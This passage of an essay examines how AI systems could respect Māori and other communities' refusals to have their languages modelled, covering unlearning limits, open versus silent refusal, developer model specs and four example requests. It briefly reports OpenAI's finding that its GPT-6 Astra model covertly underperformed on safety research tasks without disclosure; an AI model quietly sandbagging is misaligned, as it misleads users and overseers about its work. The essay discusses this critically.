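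Removing a language from a model may also leave knowledge of the culture in place. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) identified neurons that respond to a particular culture. About 76% of the effect of switching these neurons off came from those that had little to do with the culture's language. A model with no ability in the Māori language could therefore still describe a Māori ceremony in English.

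*Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models* cites earlier work that found speech data significantly harder to unlearn than text. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026) explains that speech recognisers mix information about the words with information about the speaker. Existing methods can stop a recogniser from transcribing a particular person, but nobody has yet shown how to remove traces of that person's voice and still let them use the system. An elder who withdrew her recordings might therefore be unable to use the tool those recordings helped to build.

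For a hosted chatbot, checking for the excluded language and openly refusing is currently more dependable than trying to remove the language from the model. For a model that anyone can download, unlearning before release may make the language harder to recover, but a determined user can still train the model again on a few hours of recordings.

### Why the system should say what it is doing

A system that quietly gives worse answers in an excluded language misleads its users. They will assume it is doing its best, and a learner of Māori may memorise its mistakes or think the fault is in her own Māori. If the system openly refuses, she knows to look elsewhere. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported a similar fault in its GPT-6 Astra model, which did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. OpenAI concluded that an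 open refusal would arguably have been right for many of those tasks.

An open refusal can also be misleading. "I don't speak Māori" is false if the model speaks it fluently and the company has switched it off. The system could accurately say "This service doesn't write Māori, at the request of these organisations", which also lets users who disagree know whom to argue with. Warnings also need to be specific, because people will soon stop reading a note about possible errors if the same one ends every answer.

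### Developers' published rules

OpenAI's rules for its models mostly support this kind of openness. The *Model Spec* (2025) requires a model to be explicit when it can't fulfil an instruction. In August 2026 the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

OpenAI's larger revision of October 2026, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganises the rules around five values. One of them, care, includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected" and following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A language community could reasonably claim to be among those affected by a model of its language. It is unclear from the summary whether OpenAI would agree, or how much weight the claim would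 have against a user's request.

Under these rules, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work. A language community has no role unless it is also a developer or a user. Its refusal can affect ChatGPT only if OpenAI adopts it as a boundary.

The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec also warns that a model undermines people's agency when it privately decides what they really want (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). A chatbot would make this mistake if it guessed that a Māori speaker would, on reflection, prefer to respect Te Hiku's wishes, and switched to English. The company should decide which refusals to honour, publish the list, and have the model follow it.

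Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is more direct about how to decline. Regardless of instructions from the business deploying it, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can seek help elsewhere, and should point them to emergency services when a life is at risk. It should not deliver a watered-down result while pretending otherwise. Under the constitution, Claude should also be wary of flattening the world's diversity and take seriously the views of people who would object to its actions. The constitution doesn't mention a community's authority over its language, so Claude's developers would have to work out what these commitments imply for Māori.

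### Four requests

The three positions on refusal differ less on particular requests than in their general arguments. The table shows how a system would probably handle an excluded language under each position.

| Request | Right to refuse | Cover every language | Share on the community's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| An elder with a medical emergency and no other language | Answer, as an exception | Answer and state the limits | Answer, with phrases the community has prepared |
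| A learner who wants a verb form | Decline and refer | Answer and state the limits | Take the answer from the community's dictionary |
| An outsider who wants a restricted ritual text | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| A member transcribing a family recording | Refer to the community's tool | Transcribe | Transcribe with the community's tool |

Suppose that in the emergency a right answer gains 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and acting without permission still loses 1. The system should then answer if its chance of being right exceeds (10 + 1) / (10 + 10), or 55%. If it can instead connect the elder to a human interpreter, and doing so gains 6 points, the threshold rises to 85%. The system should therefore try to reach an interpreter first and give what advice it can in the meantime.

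Someone who treats refusal as a strict limit can reach the same conclusion by holding that the community never meant its refusal to cover a dying person. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI commits to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in products such as ChatGPT, and Mowshowitz reports that the new version leaves this group of principles unchanged.

Three of the five policies would not help the elder at all: replying in English, offering to help in some other language, and refusing to help. Any system that won't answer in a language still needs at least a few sentences in it, written and recorded in advance by fluent speakers. They could cover how to call an ambulance, control bleeding and find an interpreter. Most communities that object to outside models would probably accept this, because every sentence would come from people they trust. Cases like hers are also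 rare among the communities best known for refusing, because nearly all of their members speak a well-covered language too.

The positions differ most clearly on the learner's request. She is unlikely to notice if the system is wrong, so the harm from an error is large compared with the benefit of one verb form. If there is a community dictionary, being referred to it takes her perhaps a minute, and declining is reasonable. A learner with no dictionary or teacher loses much more when the system declines. Verb forms have definite answers, so a developer with permission can test its model on a few hundred of them with a fluent speaker and publish the score. The palawa kani programme would want to know who is asking, because it puts Aboriginal learners first.

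Under all three positions, the system should refuse the request for the ritual text. Even the argument for covering every language rests on people's need for healthcare, schooling and work, not on an outsider's curiosity about a ceremony. But a developer can't block a text without knowing roughly what it contains, and a community that guards a ceremony won't want to send a company the words. The community could instead describe the type of material, and the system could decline to reproduce or invent anything of that type in any language. Safety training can be weaker in poorly covered languages, so the developer should test the refusal in the community's language as well as in English.

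Some disagreement would remain about texts that anthropologists published long ago. A historian may have good reason to ask about *Isleta Paintings*, the 1962 book of Pueblo ceremonial paintings. The system could discuss the book and the harm its publication caused without reproducing the ceremonies.

When a user brings a family recording, the system usually can't verify that she belongs to the community or that the voice on the tape is her grandmother's, since anyone can claim this. It could demand proof, but many real members have no documents, and a company that kept a register of who counts as Māori would create a new danger. The people who run the community's own tool are better placed to check, because they may know the family.

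An outside developer should therefore set a policy that does little harm even if the user is lying. Someone who already has the recording gains only a transcript. The greater danger is that a company will run a whole archive through the service to make training data, and a limit on volume reduces that risk without affecting most families. With a limit of ten hours a month, one account would need 31 months to transcribe the 310 hours that Te Hiku collected in its competition. The developer should also promise not to keep the recording or train on it. On those terms, even a firm defender of the right to refuse might let the family decide. A company that turned the family away on a council's behalf would put them in much the same position as Ray Taken Alive, who needed an outside body's permission to use his own grandmother's words.
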